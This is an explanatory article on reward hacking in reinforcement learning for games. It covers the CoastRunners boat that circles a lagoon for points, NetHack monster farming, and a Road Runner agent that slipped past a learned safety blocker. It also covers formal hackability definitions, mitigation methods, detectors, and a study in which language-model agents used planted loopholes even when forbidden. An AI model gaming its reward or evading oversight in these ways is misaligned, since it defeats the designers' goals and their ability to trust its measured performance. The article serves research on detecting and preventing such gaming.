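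Each attempt to adjust the weight by hand took hours of training, so the researchers automated it. The designer sets a minimum level of performance, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. The algorithm raises the weight on style while the agent beats this minimum and lowers it as the agent approaches the limit. Suppose the agent originally needed 10 seconds and the largest weight is 4. If the agent now needs 12 seconds, the weight is 4 × (15 − 12)/(15 − 10) = 2.4. A designer could set the weight on aggression the same way, raising it only while the agent keeps winning, say, 60% of its matches.

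Microsoft Research also reports that potential-based shaping helped the agent play in the new style while still reaching the goal. But such shaping can't make a slower path optimal, so the style may fade with further training.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over part of the designer's trial and error. In Eureka, a 2023 system for training simulated robots, a language model writes a reward as program code, agents train on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) describes two other examples. In Minecraft, rewards written by a language model raised task completion by 15 percentage points over handcrafted ones. A later version that corrected its own mistakes raised the success rate in a car-racing task from 9% to 74%.

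*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to contests between two agents. The researchers ask a language model to write a reward that raises the agent's win rate and makes it defeat its opponent within the time limit. They include the model's previous reward in the prompt so that the model can revise it. The reward's code can call the opponent's policy to check how the opponent would act, because the aim is to find and exploit that opponent's weaknesses. An agent trained this way may therefore do much worse against other opponents.

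The prompt also calls for a reward for standing properly, which the researchers consider a foundation for winning. In the sumo contest described earlier, a permanent reward for standing produced agents that stood in the centre and didn't fight. The prompt also requires a certain level of complexity, and each extra term gives agents another reward they can collect without trying to win. Stating in the prompt that the agent should win doesn't remove this risk. Researchers can reject a reward that teaches agents to stand still if they compare candidates by win rate, but they may select it if they compare candidates by how much reward the agents earn.

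Nair and Karim instead have the language model choose tactics for five agents fighting a computer-controlled opponent. Every five seconds, the model picks one of four tactics, such as surrounding the opponent or attacking aggressively. The agents had already learned from shaping rewards what each tactic means. Nair and Karim found a fault in these rewards during training and had to change them before the agents learned stably.

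Against an opponent that switched tactics, the language model raised the agents' win rate from 11% to 24%. But it chose to surround the opponent 84% of the time, whichever opponent they faced, which made the agents do worse against an aggressive one. The model only chose between tactics the agents had already learned, so it couldn't correct a reward that had trained them badly.

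## CoastRunners and NetHack: when the score replaces the goal

Many games already keep a score, so a designer can train an agent on it instead of writing a reward. But the game's makers chose that score to entertain people, and a player can sometimes score highly without finishing the game. In both the boat race *CoastRunners* and the dungeon game *NetHack*, players can keep collecting points without getting closer to the end.

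### A boat that never finished the race

Most people who play *CoastRunners* try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, though, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

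The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still 20% higher on average than human players' scores, and higher than a boat could reach by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But adding potential-based shaping for progress along the course wouldn't have solved the problem, because circling already earned a higher score than racing.

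A bonus for finishing would only partly help. Suppose the boat earns 10 points a second in the lagoon, a race takes one minute and earns 500 points, and the time limit is ten minutes. Circling the whole time earns 6,000 points, while circling for nine minutes and then racing earns 5,900 plus the bonus. Any bonus above 100 would therefore get the boat to finish, but only in the last minute. Without discounting, no bonus would make it race immediately. A penalty of more than 10 points a second would, because each extra second in the lagoon would then lower its total.

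OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or having people judge its episodes. A very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. OpenAI also suggested training the agent on many similar games so that it could infer that finishing matters in a race, though it could also infer the wrong reward for an unusual game. OpenAI reported no tests of these ideas on *CoastRunners*.

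Human oversight can also have gaps. In the game *Road Runner*, agents learned to die near the end of the first level so that they could repeat it and score again. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues trained a network on human examples to block such actions, but their agent found a corner of the screen where the network failed to stop it from getting killed.

### Killing monsters near the entrance

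In *NetHack*, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon of about fifty levels and carry it back out. The 2021 NetHack Challenge ranked agents first by how often they completed the game and then by their score. No agent completed the game, so the score decided the ranking. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

*NetHack* gives four points for each experience point, which players earn mainly by killing monsters. Reaching a new dungeon level gives 50 points. Killing two monsters worth ten experience points each therefore adds 80 points, more than reaching a new level does. New monsters keep appearing, while the points for a new level come only once, and deeper levels are more dangerous.

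Fighting near the entrance can make sense. Human players also strengthen their characters before going deeper, and an agent that descends too early soon dies. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent is preparing to go deeper or has just stopped there. Many of the strongest entries followed hand-written rules, so a programmer rather than a learning algorithm chose this tactic for them.

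*CoastRunners* and *NetHack* both let a player collect the same kind of reward again without making progress, as the refilling shields did in *StarCraft II*. *NetHack*'s points for depth are safer in this respect, because an agent can't earn them twice by going up and down the same stairs.

### When a proxy is hackable

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When people played *CoastRunners*, a high score was probably a fair sign of a good race because they were trying to finish anyway, but it stopped being one when an agent tried only to raise the score.

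Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave an exact definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the true one. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

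It is unhackable if a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. Suppose the true reward is 1 for finishing the race and 0 otherwise. One boat finishes with 1,000 points, and another circles the lagoon for 1,200. The score is hackable because switching from the first boat's policy to the second's raises the proxy return by 200 but lowers the true return by 1.

Almost every useful proxy is hackable in this sense, even one that looks reliable. Consider three invented policies for a fighting game.

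| Policy | Win rate | Average damage reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50 |
| B | 50% | 60 |
| C | 80% | 200 |

The damage reward ranks these policies in the same order as the win rate. If the agent could choose only among these three, the reward would be unhackable. But an agent can also switch between policies at random. One that fights like C in 45% of its matches and like A in the rest has a win rate of 47% and an average damage reward of 117.5. It earns nearly twice as much reward as B but wins less often.

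This works because the damage reward doesn't rise in proportion to the win rate. Moving from A to B raises the win rate by 30 percentage points and the damage reward by 10, while moving from B to C raises the win rate by the same amount and the damage reward by 140. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition. A proxy that gives every policy the same return can't mislead an agent, but it also gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy.

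The definition is strict because one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, whether or not training leads to it. In the duel calculated by hand, the proxy is still hackable after subtracting reward for refilled shields. With a win bonus of 100, farming forever returns about 20, while waiting 300 steps and then killing the enemy returns about 9. But killing the enemy immediately returns the most, so an agent that finds the best policy does what the designer wants.

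### A good sign among ordinary players

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) proposed a definition that compares the trained agent with a reference policy, such as the way ordinary people play. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, restate it and build on it. The proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy:

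$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - m_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} \cdot \frac{R_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right]$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

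A damage reward can pass the correlation test and still lead to reward hacking. Suppose an enemy sometimes recovers lost health. The damage reward is 1 for any hit, but the true reward is 1 only for a hit that does lasting damage. The table shows how often each kind of step occurs for three invented fighters.

| | Ordinary players | Skilled agent | Farming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits that do lasting damage | 30% | 50% | 0% |
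| Hits on health that the enemy recovers | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| Other steps | 69% | 49% | 40% |
| Damage reward per step | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| True reward per step | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Among ordinary players, the two rewards differ on only 1% of steps, so their correlation is about 0.98. A researcher who checked the damage reward against recorded human matches would find it excellent. But the farming agent earns almost twice as much damage reward as the players and makes no progress. We can learn little about this agent from the correlation, which depends mostly on what ordinary players do often, because the agent spends most of its time on something they hardly ever do.

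### More ability and more optimisation

A flaw in the reward may do no harm until an agent is good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward fell suddenly when agents passed a certain level of ability, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

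The duel calculated by hand can produce the same kind of drop. Suppose the win bonus is 240 and the enemy has 5 health left and no shield. A fighter that deals 5 damage a step gets 245 for the final hit and no more than about 220 for letting the shield refill and farming it forever, so it kills the enemy. A fighter that deals 10 damage a step faces the same choice when the enemy has 10 health left. It gets 250 for the final hit but about 271 for farming, so it farms. Doubling the fighter's damage per step, with the same reward, changes its best policy from winning every match to never winning.

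In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) examined when to stop training on an imperfect proxy. During such training, the true return often rises at first and falls later. They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose position depends on how often it takes each action in each situation, and each reward as the direction in which its return rises fastest. At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches the limits of what is possible in the game, it has to move along them and turns away from that direction.

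Suppose the designer knows that the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are at most 30 degrees apart. As long as the path stays within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction, it is at most 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, so the true return can't fall. Beyond 60 degrees the true return might fall, so training stops. This rule can also stop training while the agent is still improving, and the designer needs a reliable upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

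Laidlaw and colleagues instead discourage the agent from moving far from the reference policy. Their method, ORPO, maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

The symbol $\mu$ stands for how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and $\chi^2$ measures the difference between the two sets of frequencies. $\chi^2$ becomes very large when the agent often does something that the reference policy rarely does. In the table's example, the penalty is 0.04 for the skilled agent and 0.59 for the farming agent. Subtracting it lowers the skilled agent's damage reward from 0.51 to 0.47 and the farming agent's from 0.60 to 0.01. Ordinary players get 0.31, so the skilled agent now ranks first and the farming agent last.

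These results came before the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, who treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward that has the same correlation with the proxy and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, this means maximising

$$r\,J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)^2}$$

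The result is also a lower limit on how much the policy's true return exceeds that of the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. For the skilled agent in the example, the limit is a gain of 0.41, and the actual gain is 0.44. For the farming agent, the limit and the actual result are both a loss of 0.65. The guarantee doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does, because the correlation gives no information about them.

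In five environments modelled on real-world problems, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's. Some advantage is to be expected there, since their method maximises worst-case returns, but their policies also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward. Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so researchers can see which weights would hurt the agent most. In a fighting game, the features could be damage dealt, damage taken and kills.

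Both methods require the designer to choose a value for $r$. A low value protects the agent against more kinds of error, while a high one relies more on the proxy. Both methods also make it harder for an agent to find good strategies that people don't use. Dharna and colleagues recount how the program AlphaGo broke a convention of Go in a 2016 match, with a move so strange that players thought its operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won that game. A penalty for leaving ordinary play would discourage farming, but it would also discourage moves like this one.

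### Checking whether the agent still pursues the goal

Designers can usually count wins even when they don't train on them, so the simplest check is to log the win rate separately from the return. If the return keeps rising while the win rate stalls or falls, the agent has probably found rewards that don't depend on winning. This problem can't be seen in a benchmark that records only the score, where the circling boat would have ranked above human racers.

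As in the duel, a long match and high total damage can be signs that an agent is farming damage before it wins. Cautious play may also lengthen a match, so researchers have to watch recordings to see what the agent was doing. Recordings of the highest-scoring matches are especially useful, because a newly discovered exploit may appear there before it affects the average score.

Researchers can also change the proxy and score the same agent again. Suppose a racing boat hits 100 different targets once each, and a circling boat hits three targets 40 times each. With one point per hit, the racer scores 100 and the circling boat scores 120. If each target counts only once, the racer still scores 100, but the circling boat's score drops to 3. A large drop helps researchers decide which behavior to examine, though it doesn't prove that the agent was exploiting the original proxy, since the new one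 could be faulty.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) propose a general method based on controlled changes of this kind in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Their Evaluator Stress Test separates real improvements from gains that depend on exploitable features, such as a bug in a game's physics or the formatting of a language model's answer. Changing the physics slightly should lower an agent's score if it depends on the bug, but not if it reflects real improvement.

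An earlier version of the study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), evaluates a combination of six automatic detectors and doesn't include the stress test. The researchers ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes (recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were correct (precision).

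If these rates applied to all the labelled episodes, the detectors would catch about 375 of 459 hacking episodes and raise about 103 false alarms. They would be much less precise where hacking is rare. In 10,000 episodes with only 100 cases of hacking, they would catch about 82 and raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. Shihab and colleagues also used the detectors to label the other 13,091 episodes, but they don't use those labels to measure accuracy, because that would mean checking the detectors against their own output.

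One detector compares the proxy reward with the true reward, and removing it reduced the system's accuracy more than removing any other detector. Another checks whether the correlation between the two rewards has fallen within the last 50 steps. This check would not work directly for a fighting game with wins as the true reward, because most stretches of 50 steps contain no win or loss. The designer would have to compare damage with wins over many matches. A third detector flags unusual sequences of actions, so it could also flag an agent that has found a new and better way to play.

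Hacking usually appeared between episodes 200 and 800, once the agents were skilled enough to find exploits, so a single check early in training could miss it. It developed gradually in 67% of cases, appeared within 10 to 20 episodes in 24%, and came and went in the remaining 9%, where a single check at the end could miss it too.

Shihab and colleagues also varied the reward across 600 training runs. Hacking was 31.2% lower when the reward closely matched the true objective, and 18.7% lower with dense rewards than with sparse ones. Complex rewards increased it by 9.4%. So frequent rewards don't necessarily encourage hacking, and if they lead towards the goal, they can make the agent less likely to exploit another source of reward. These runs used five specially built environments, so the percentages may not apply to damage rewards in commercial games.

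Even the win rate can be a proxy for what a designer wants. In the same study's simulated competitive game, agents won 89% of matches but scored only 23% for the quality of their play. The low quality score matters if the designer wants an enjoyable opponent and not just one that wins.

Researchers now measure the same failure in agents based on language models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed known loopholes in text-based games and automatically recorded when an agent used one, without needing expert labels. They tested 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three games each. Averaged over four kinds of loophole, the models used a loophole in 17.2% of runs, with rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further tests with five of the models, most used loopholes more often as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding loophole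 use reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Over a longer series of games, a model that used a loophole once almost always used one again. A model that rarely used one kind of loophole could still use another often, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the next.
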